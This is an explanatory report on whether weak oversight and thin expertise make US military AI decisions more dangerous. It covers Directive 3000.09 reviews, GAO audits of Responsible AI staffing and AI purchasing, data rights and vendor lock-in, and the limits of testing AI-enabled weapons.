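# Do weak oversight and limited government understanding of AI make military and national-security decisions more dangerous?

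## What is military AI used for, and who is supposed to check it?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that once needed human perception or judgment, such as spotting vehicles in aerial footage, ranking targets, drafting documents or steering a weapon. The United States has the fullest public record of its use. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), radio station KJZZ's account of an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Far less is public about what these systems do in combat, and much of the evidence there comes from unnamed officials or unpublished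 government inquiries.

A common worry is that armed forces adopt AI faster than they build the staff, tests and outside checks needed to judge it, and that this makes their decisions more dangerous. The worry combines two problems, an expertise gap and weak oversight. An expertise gap is the difference between what officials know about an AI system and what they need to know to buy, test or use it well. Oversight is checking by someone other than the system's user or seller, with access to the facts and the power to require changes. It is weak if the checker lacks independence, access or power.

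### Four uses

Sorting intelligence is probably the least visible use. Sensors collect more than analysts can look at, so software goes through the material first and flags what seems important. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects for its October 2026 audit, and KJZZ lists surveillance processing among the jobs those projects do. An analyst still judges whatever the software flags, but may never see the material it passes over.

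Other software recommends targets. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds and helps US forces find and rank targets. It is a decision-support system, so it sorts, summarises or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The same Bloomberg story, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes a current practice in which a human initiates each action, and an expected move to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

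Chatbots for staff work have spread fastest. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, a month before a Pentagon memo called for an "AI-first" force. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that staff use it to write memos, make slides and draft award packages, and that some doubt it can do much more. Others worry about invented answers and leaks of sensitive data.

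The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 80,000 users at launch (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Two months later the Pentagon claimed a million "unique users" (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By the start of July the platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to the head of the Pentagon's AI office (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September the Pentagon opened ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The latest figure is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), which would be about two-thirds of that workforce.

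A "unique user" in these counts may have logged in only once. The 1.5 million reported for June was more likely a running total than the number of *daily* users, as Constantin calls it. The total a few weeks later was 1.7 million, so a daily count of 1.5 million would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform came back every day. All the numbers come from the Pentagon, and none of them measures how much anyone relies on the answers.

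The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that select targets themselves. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A ship's defensive gun that fires by itself on incoming missiles meets the definition, even if a sailor watches and can stop it. A homing missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular tank does not, because the pilot chose the target. The definition depends on who selects the target, not on whether the weapon uses AI, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. That may be how an official can deny that the Pentagon's AI selects targets even though the Pentagon has rules for weapons that select their own.

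### One weapon, from requirement to review

An armed drone could, for example, search an area for enemy tanks after launch and attack the ones it finds. Directive 3000.09 sets out most of the checks such a drone would face.

The process starts when combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run US operations, identify a need for the drone. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses that need. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, works with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to turn the department's five ethical principles for AI into requirements concrete enough to test. This is hard because a principle such as "reliable" is of little use to a tester until somebody has set an error rate and the conditions in which it has to hold.

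A programme office, the team in the Army, Navy or Air Force that runs the purchase, picks a supplier. Before formal development can begin, the drone needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They have to verify, among other things, that:

- the design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
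- the drone will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get new input from its operator;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- a plan for realistic testing exists, and lawyers have done a preliminary review.

The service that owns the drone then tests it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the tests during development. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) oversees the standards for realistic trials, in which an adversary adapts and tries to defeat the system. But the test office approves test plans only for major programmes and others designated for its oversight. A cheap drone might be neither, in which case the service would still have to test it, but without the office's approval of the plan. Congress may loosen oversight further.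 A section of the Senate's draft defence law for 2027 would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. One organisation could then both use such weapons and test them.

The drone needs a second approval before it is fielded, and for this one the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary. By then, lawyers must have completed a full review. The approvers must also verify that trained operators can understand the controls, that someone will monitor for changes in the drone's surroundings and data, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality. *Notification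 of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text from the U.S. Congress, provides for a section of the US Code on notice of such waivers.

Once the drone is in use, responsibility passes to the combatant commander, who must use it only in ways that were tested and approved and must obey the law of war. If the algorithms, the mission or the kind of target change substantially, the drone needs both approvals again.

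The directive provides for monitoring and for new tests after a change, but it doesn't assign anyone to investigate when a strike goes wrong. That falls to general oversight channels: the command's own investigation, the Pentagon's inspector general, GAO, committees of Congress, and the courts if someone with standing sues. GAO and Congress can also step in earlier. GAO's October audit included some projects in their early stages, and Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing for autonomous weapons.

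Few of these bodies fully meet the definition of oversight. The CDAO issues guidance on testing AI in weapons but also supports the Maven Smart System, so it is partly a supplier to the forces whose tools it helps judge. Its head reports to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Michael is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development, and he encourages staff to use GenAI.mil. GAO is independent of all of them but can only recommend changes. Congress can compel changes, but it depends heavily on what the Pentagon reports to it. Pentagon officials now boast of using GenAI.mil to write those reports, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. If the chatbot introduces a mistake and nobody catches it, Congress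 will be relying on bad information.

### Which rules bind

Directive 3000.09 binds the whole Defense Department, which wrote it and can rewrite it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that this phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

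The directive's scope matters more for most military AI. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. GenAI.mil is plainly outside. A stand-alone platform that ranks targets, such as Maven, is probably outside too, although its output may determine where a missile lands. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing that gap by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants a more modest update, arguing that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

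It is unclear whether the directive changed in 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April.

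The Responsible AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo that stress verification and real-time monitoring among other things, are a weaker kind of rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's audit, told KJZZ that the document is "not a department instruction" but that the department has signalled that staff should implement it. The rules for weapons are somewhat firmer, because Directive 3000.09 requires anyone putting AI into them to follow the older ethical principles that the tenets grew out of. The directive does not extend this requirement to chatbots or targeting software.

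The Pentagon can write binding rules on AI when it wants to. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported that an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires humans to review AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical code. Guidance from October implements an order to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Its template contract terms give suppliers 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*.

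*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. The memo sets enforceable procedures that encourage speed. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. An official who refuses a request has to document the reason and send it to a central task force. The release lists no matching duty for an official who approves one.

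Allied standards are no more exact than the American one, since they also depend on what someone decides is appropriate. According to a comparison in The Cove, an Australian Army site, Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### Not knowing and not checking

Officials can lack expertise even where oversight works. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reported that officials at some federal agencies had trouble reaching data scientists and other experts who could evaluate contractors' proposals. Oversight worked in this case, since an outside auditor found the problem and published it.

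Officials who seem to understand AI's risks may still tell the public little about its use. The Joint Staff says it developed its new targeting doctrine over several years, with exercises and wargames, and the doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone. Yet the Joint Staff approved it without public disclosure, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. The CDAO may also be becoming less open. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and experts have since urged it to disclose as much as it did under its old name, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Neither case proves that oversight failed, because congressional committees may have seen what the public has not.

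Weak oversight and limited understanding make each other worse. A programme office without its own experts has to rely on the supplier's claims about how well a system works, and it passes those claims on to whoever checks the purchase. A checker without experts will ask whether a test took place but miss that it was the wrong test. Without outside review, an office can go for years without learning what it doesn't know, because it is badly placed to notice the gaps itself.

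### The claim in four steps

The claim that these problems make military decisions more dangerous is a chain, and evidence can break it at any link.

1. A gap exists: officials lack knowledge they need, or nobody independent checks their work.
2. The gap lets an error in or through. Suppose the drone's supplier trained it on pictures of tanks in open desert, and nobody in the programme office knew to ask. The drone now takes some farm machinery for tanks.
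3. Other safeguards miss the error. The realistic trials include no farmland, the lawyers review the design on paper, and the commander trusts the approval.
4. Harm follows. The drone destroys a harvester and kills its driver.

Evidence that one step happened is only weak evidence that the next one did. Staffing records and audits can show that a gap exists, which is the first step, but not whether the other three followed. If each of those three followed the one before it half the time, one gap in eight would end in harm. Accident investigations start from the harm and work backwards, so they miss errors that a safeguard caught.

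Well-informed and closely watched organisations also kill the wrong people, because intelligence is wrong or time is short. Weak oversight and limited understanding therefore make decisions more dangerous only if they lead to harm that such an organisation would have avoided. If a commander would have ordered the same strike anyway, the gap in oversight or understanding made no difference. To show that a better-informed or better-checked organisation would have acted differently, one needs to identify something that an expert or outside checker would probably have found early enough to matter, and a person with the power and will to act on it.

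Officials who understood AI better might also use more of it. In the defence journal War on the Rocks, a writer whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 recalls that many people in the department wrongly believed the old version prohibited autonomous weapons. If anyone shelved a useful weapon because of that belief, the lack of expertise caused harm there too, though it wouldn't appear in any accident report.

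## Does the Pentagon have the people and rules to buy AI well?

Companies built nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford researchers cited by GAO, so the Pentagon has to buy much of the AI it uses. To buy well, it needs people who can judge a product and rules that require them to do so before committing money. GAO has found gaps in both, and in a few cases its audits show the consequences.

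### The people at the centre

The fullest evidence on staff comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It reviews "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Responsible AI Division, a small team in the CDAO, supports that work across the department. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the review. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three. Its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

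Ten people could never have vetted every purchase. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that the department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and that CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher. The CDAO provides guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The seven vacancies therefore leave an Army team with fewer people to ask for advice, but they don't show that the Army itself lacks people who can judge a targeting program.

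The team could also try asking its counterparts elsewhere. Since 2021 the Pentagon has had a Responsible AI Working Council for this purpose, but the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times. Officials from four Pentagon organisations told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have eased. Air Force officials, for example, were building their own system for governing AI and had trouble finding out how others did it. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter that sets its members' duties or how often it meets, so it could easily lapse again.

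The Pentagon is also behind on its own plan. In June 2022 it set out 64 tasks for putting Responsible AI into practice, and 29 of them were incomplete in April 2026. This count is a crude measure because it may give naming a Responsible AI lead in each organisation, one of the first tasks finished, the same weight as building a test tool. For buyers, a very important part of the plan is an acquisition toolkit with criteria for evaluating AI systems and standard contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. The Pentagon assigned this toolkit to the CDAO, which was still developing it as of September 2025, according to GAO.

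Reorganisation probably explains some of the delay. The DoD Inspector General found that the directive setting out the CDAO's role was still a draft in June 2024, about two years after the office replaced its predecessor, and that others in the department had no clear account of its responsibilities. The Pentagon has since issued a directive, but in August 2025 it moved the CDAO down a level, so that it reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that bringing the Pentagon's innovation offices together lets his own move "much more quickly". He may be right about delivering software, but CDAO officials also told GAO that they had left the Responsible AI posts empty because of the restructuring.

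### Ten projects out of 378

For the same review, GAO asked ten services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. They included the Army, Cyber Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, mostly while the council was not meeting.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and four said they had not. The teams that had found none are arguably the greater concern, because any system that recognises targets or advises on tactics has operational risks, and a competent buyer is supposed to find them. Some of those teams may have been too early in development to have looked.

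Four officials said that their project's requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", KJZZ reported. EconoTimes describes the same survey answer as no requirements matching the tenets. A requirement is something the system has to do, such as reach a minimum accuracy. It's hard to tell how serious this is, because officials could have given the same answer about a project with a strict accuracy requirement that nobody wrote with the tenets in mind or a project with no accuracy requirement at all.

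The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, but three did not know whether anyone would. An AI system can become less reliable over time, a problem known as model drift, often because the world stops resembling its training data. If nobody monitors for drift, the first sign of it may be a mistake in the field. Buyers who want the supplier to help with monitoring generally have to put that in the contract, so they need to plan for it before the purchase.

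In their written responses, the Marine Corps and the Air Force described obstacles that hiring alone would not remove. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force complained that it had too little insight into the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. An expert who can't find out what a supplier trained a model on can still test it, but has less idea where to look for failures.

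Other results were better. Nine of the ten organisations had included oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to include oversight activities.

These ten projects are less than 3 per cent of the known total, and GAO did not choose them at random. It warns against generalising from them, so "four in ten" does not mean that about 150 Pentagon projects have the same fault. The officials were also describing their own work, and they answered before the January 2026 memo that called for an "AI-first" force. GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, but conditions elsewhere in the department may have improved or worsened since the survey.

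### A workforce that nobody has counted

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills, so it could not tell whether it had enough AI experts. The department had described the types of work involved and listed some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not labelled the jobs in its personnel databases, made anyone responsible for finishing identifying the workforce or set a deadline.

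GAO made three recommendations. As of September 2025, two were open and the Pentagon had partly addressed the third, which concerned its staffing plans. Those plans now include pilot schemes for hiring AI specialists but still use inconsistent terms for these workers. The Pentagon at first agreed only in part with the other two recommendations. In August 2024 it promised to label AI jobs by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibilities by the end of March 2027, but said it would need more money. It then gave GAO no update for at least a year.

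The September 2026 date has passed. GAO still listed its workforce recommendation as open in May 2026, and in October it suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to put someone in charge of the work and set a timeline.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon lost about a tenth of its civilian staff. It eliminated roughly 78,000 of more than 793,000 civilian positions in 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The department approved about 53,200 applications to resign with pay until the end of September, and because of a hiring freeze it took on about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years, MeriTalk reported. (The two figures add up to more than 78,000, presumably because some of those who took the offer would have left that year anyway.)

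The law forbids the defence secretary to cut the civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports on another GAO audit, which found that the Pentagon had done some analyses but had not done them consistently. Officials told GAO that the cuts had helped streamline the organisation but had also strained its staff.

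The Pentagon had never identified its AI workforce, so it is not known how many of the people who left understood AI. The cuts may have barely affected AI specialists, or may have affected them more than most staff, since people whose skills are in demand at private companies can resign with the least risk. Hegseth's separate cuts to the test office are easier to trace.

### What a weak buyer loses

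The supplier of an AI system nearly always knows more about it than the buyer. The supplier knows which images it used for training, where the system failed in its own trials and what the system costs to run. A buyer without experts may have little evidence beyond a demonstration, and the supplier chooses what to show. This hurts good suppliers too, because a buyer who can't tell a good system from a bad one has no reason to pay more for the good one.

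GAO's April 2026 audit has the best evidence on how this works in practice. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies: the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they illustrate problems but don't show how common those problems are. All four agencies had trouble getting access to experts, and Veterans Affairs staff buying a system to help with benefits claims struggled to choose criteria for judging the bids.

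**Requirements.** One of the Pentagon's four cases was Maven, an NGA programme that picks out possible targets in imagery for people to assess. It is separate from Palantir's Maven Smart System. NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon at first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The officials' way of developing software depended on weekly deliveries, but the contracts did not clearly require these, so the officials found they could not hold suppliers to them. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award the next contracts.

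A contract for an AI system should specify who may use the input data, the trained model and its outputs. The government's data rights depend partly on who paid for the development, and buyers have to work out which rights they will need before they know how the system will turn out. Maven officials found this hard. They wanted enough rights to let other companies compete for later work, and they held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff to settle the wording. Afterwards, they still wanted more training on data rights.

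An agency that does not secure the data rights it needs may be unable to make full use of a system it buys, as a case from outside the military shows. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, bought a system that assesses building damage from aerial images, but did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract. FEMA officials told GAO that they therefore could not share the system's results with other federal and state agencies, a serious drawback in a disaster-relief tool.

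Lacking rights to data and models also makes it expensive to leave a supplier. Suppose the Army wants to replace the company behind its target-recognition software, but that company owns the labelled images and the trained model. A competitor would have to label new images and train a new model. The existing supplier can therefore raise its price by nearly the cost of that work and still be cheaper than switching. Being stuck with one supplier is especially harmful in a market that changes this fast. A senior GSA official compared the AI market to search engines in the early 2000s, when a buyer could easily have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it.

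The Pentagon has had the same trouble with ordinary weapons. GAO reviewed five weapon programmes and found that none fully met the department's policy on planning for intellectual property, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. Programmes without the technical data to do their own maintenance can end up relying on one company, paying more and waiting longer for repairs. The Pentagon has told GAO that missing data rights reduced the readiness of some weapons. This is evidence that poor buying can harm the military, but it does not come from AI systems. The problem could be worse with AI, because a model may need retraining whenever conditions change.

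The Army received proposals for AI-assisted targeting on the XM-30, its planned infantry combat vehicle, that included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. It turned them down and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. That was sound buying, but a high licence fee is easy to notice. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to keep it running.

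A buyer's knowledge can matter more under some types of contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. It used "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from federal purchasing regulations. These agreements are more flexible and appeal to companies that don't usually sell to the government, but they may lack the standard clauses that let officials see a contractor's costs. Officials therefore have to decide for themselves which protections to include. If they know the field, they may get a better contract than the standard one, but otherwise they may not notice that a protection is missing.

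Sometimes an agency acquires AI without deciding to buy it. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Such upgrades arrive quickly and can be useful, but the contract may have no terms on AI, which leaves the agency with little protection if costs rise or the model becomes less reliable.

### Testing before the contract

A buyer can make up for some of its ignorance by testing. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memo on how agencies should buy AI. According to GAO, it encourages agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract and throughout the system's life. Agencies that run independent evaluations should use data that the supplier cannot access and that is as close as possible to the data the system will process in use. A supplier that has seen the test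 data can tune its system to pass, and a system that does well on clear images may do badly in smoke or snow.

The memo's provision on testing is fairly weak. GAO's audit describes it as something agencies "are encouraged" to do in one place and "should" do in another. Neither wording bans buying untested AI. Other provisions are firmer, such as the direction to include contract terms on data, intellectual property and dependence on one supplier.

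It is also unclear whether the memo covers national-security systems, the legal category that includes most computer systems for intelligence, command and weapons. GAO applied the memo to the Pentagon's purchasing policies, but its audit does not settle this question. If the memo excludes these systems, it would apply to many office tools but probably not to Maven or the XM-30's targeting software. An exemption would not be surprising, since the Pentagon is already exempt from a requirement that most agencies publish a list of their AI uses.

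The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it, and calls for models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. Neither condition measures how often a system makes errors such as mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. The strategy also calls for measuring how new AI affects the mission, which could guide buyers better if the Pentagon has people to do it.

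Buying AI by a quicker route can leave an agency unable to require testing. A common objection to more testing is that it would slow down purchases that are already too slow. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. A new contract would have missed FEMA's deadlines for a generative AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, so FEMA used an existing one. That contract did not allow it to require the supplier to test the system after the award. Homeland Security has since retired the tool, though GAO does not connect this with the lack of testing.

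Maven's officials gave relatively small contracts to several AI companies and tested what they produced before making larger commitments. The government pays for some systems it will not keep, but it sees how each one performs and has competitors to turn to later. GSA does something similar for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies. It runs leading models through the same set of tests and repeats them over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

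Other agencies can't simply copy these tests. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist, because the systems vary so much. Each use needs its own test, and designing one takes the kind of expert agencies say they lack.

### Lessons that stay in one office

Maven's staff seem to have become better buyers through experience. They involved computer scientists, testers and cybersecurity experts in their decisions, wrote more specific terms on data, and studied costs over time. Other Pentagon teams could have used these lessons, but the department did not require anyone to record such lessons, and neither did the other three agencies. Officials at all four agencies told GAO they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

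FEMA staff, for example, kept no record of the problems they found in a damage-assessment system. They noticed that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to become less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier, and FEMA later renewed its use of the supplier for 12 months. Colleagues elsewhere in the country could have relied on the system after a flood without knowing its weaknesses. Homeland Security retired the system by February 2026, and GAO does not report that anyone came to harm. The same thing could happen with military software that detects vehicles instead of houses, where mistakes would be more dangerous.

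GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no definite plan or timeline for writing any, according to Fox News' *Defense Department needs widespread AI acquisition guidance, government report says*. The Pentagon agreed that it should write some, but more than two years later its acquisition toolkit was still unfinished.

### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon has mostly agreed with GAO. It accepted the April recommendation to collect lessons from AI purchases. In October it accepted by email both of GAO's new recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October and did not answer NPR's question about its timetable, KJZZ reported. Eight days is too short to count as a failure, but the 2023 workforce recommendations show that agreement does not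 always produce results.

Hegseth made a stronger argument against this kind of process in a January speech, when he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". GAO argues that Responsible AI speeds adoption because people are quicker to use systems they trust, and the Pentagon made the same case in its own 2022 plan. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

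Neither position has much evidence behind it. GAO's audits do not examine whether projects that had more help with Responsible AI reached troops sooner or worked better than projects that had less. Hegseth did not cite a useful system that the Responsible AI council or the division's few staff had delayed.

Empty posts, unfinished tasks and a council without a charter are gaps in process that don't prove harm, and they would matter little if project teams had enough expertise of their own. Some AI purchases did cause problems, as Maven and FEMA found. Homeland Security's cyber agency also finished some purchasing work late because it had trouble getting access to data scientists. But none of the audits traces a bad military decision to a purchase that better-informed officials would have refused.

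## What can testing show before a system is used, and who does it?

Testing the tank-hunting drone over farmland would probably soon reveal that it mistakes farm machinery for tanks. Whether anyone tests it there depends on who runs the test and what they are trying to find out.

### From the supplier's lab to the field

The supplier tests the system first. Its engineers usually set aside some labelled pictures before training and later count how many the model gets right. This test is cheap, and engineers can repeat it every day. But these pictures tend to come from the same collection as the training pictures. If the whole collection shows desert, the drone can score 99 per cent and still attack a harvester when it is used over farmland.

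When the supplier delivers the drone, the buyer runs an acceptance test to check that it meets the contract. This protects the buyer from a supplier who has not delivered what they promised, but it does little about a contract with the wrong requirements. If the contract specifies accuracy on desert images, the drone passes again.

Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity tests at this stage to include "representative users and an operationally representative environment". In an operational test of the drone, soldiers would launch it in the rain over mixed farmland while another unit hid its tanks and set out decoys.

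Equipment that works in some respects can still fail at this stage. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* describes the test office's findings for 2025. A new jammer for Navy aircraft did at least as well as the old one against the threats on the test range, but the office judged it unsuitable for missions, mainly because it was unreliable. An infrared sensor for fighter jets could detect realistic targets at useful distances, but operational tests revealed problems that limited its value in air combat.

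The Pentagon has adapted these methods to AI. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), operational testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set must include examples unlike the training data, so that a model cannot pass by doing well only on familiar cases. Programme managers must also give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The Air Force's complaint about proprietary models suggests that this access can be hard to get unless the contract provides for it.

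### Why a missile is easier to test

Testers can learn a lot about a missile from a few firings because they can use physics to predict how it will behave in conditions they haven't tested. If it hits a target at 20 kilometres and at 40, it will very probably hit one at 30. A weapon's behaviour can change abruptly in some conditions, such as near the speed of sound, but engineers know about those in advance.

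According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), machine learning, in which a model learns rules from examples, rarely comes with a theory like that. A small change in the input can produce a very different output, and the conditions in which a model fails may be scattered among those in which it works. The drone might recognise a tank in sun and in rain but miss it at dusk, and the tester would have no theory from which to predict that failure. Because average results can hide such failures, the guidebook recommends measuring worst-case performance separately, with testers searching for inputs that make the model fail and using each result to choose the next test.

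Performance also depends heavily on training data and on where the system operates. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence, according to Military Times. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, blamed the wrong training data. The false confidence was arguably worse than the low accuracy, because an operator who saw "90 per cent" would have had little reason to check the program's results.

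A missile that passes its tests stays much the same for years, but an AI supplier may replace a model within weeks. An update that fixes one error can introduce another, so old test results only partly apply to the new version. The Pentagon's manual requires a plan for monitoring each system after it is fielded, with criteria for retesting it. But some officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would carry out these plans.

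Chatbots are even harder to test, because they have no fixed list of tasks. A tester can't try everything that 3 million people might ask, and a model that summarises reports well may be bad at arithmetic or military law. The guidebook calls the testing of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, "still in its infancy". The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing does not apply to generative AI, but is due to be updated once test procedures mature. Unless the Pentagon has since updated it, the manual does not cover any of the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

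The exclusion also matters outside the office. The Maven Smart System has used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times. Testers could still examine a job as specific as ranking targets by comparing the model's rankings with those of experienced officers on cases it has never seen. They would have to test every job the model is given. Governments also test frontier models for dangerous abilities, which the next section covers, but a model can do well on those tests and still rank targets badly.

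### What 300 clean trials prove

Even a perfect test record proves less than it seems to. As an illustration, suppose the drone goes through 300 trials without a single mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95 per cent upper bound, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

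(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1 per cent, which still allows up to 10 errors in 1,000 uses. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent.

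Trials are often not independent. Three hundred pictures from one flight over one valley share the same light, season and terrain, so a tester may learn little more from them than from a handful. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so three thousand desert trials without a failure don't establish a limit on how often the drone fails over farmland.

Missiles are tested too few times for this arithmetic alone to show that they are reliable. FlightGlobal reports that one Navy missile succeeded in only one of three tests in 2025. Even three successes would, by the count alone, have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. Testers can accept so few firings because they also rely on physics and well-understood simulations. They have less theory to rely on with AI, so they need more trials. A computer can run a model on thousands of stored images quickly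 and cheaply, but trials with soldiers, bad weather and an opponent who adapts are expensive.

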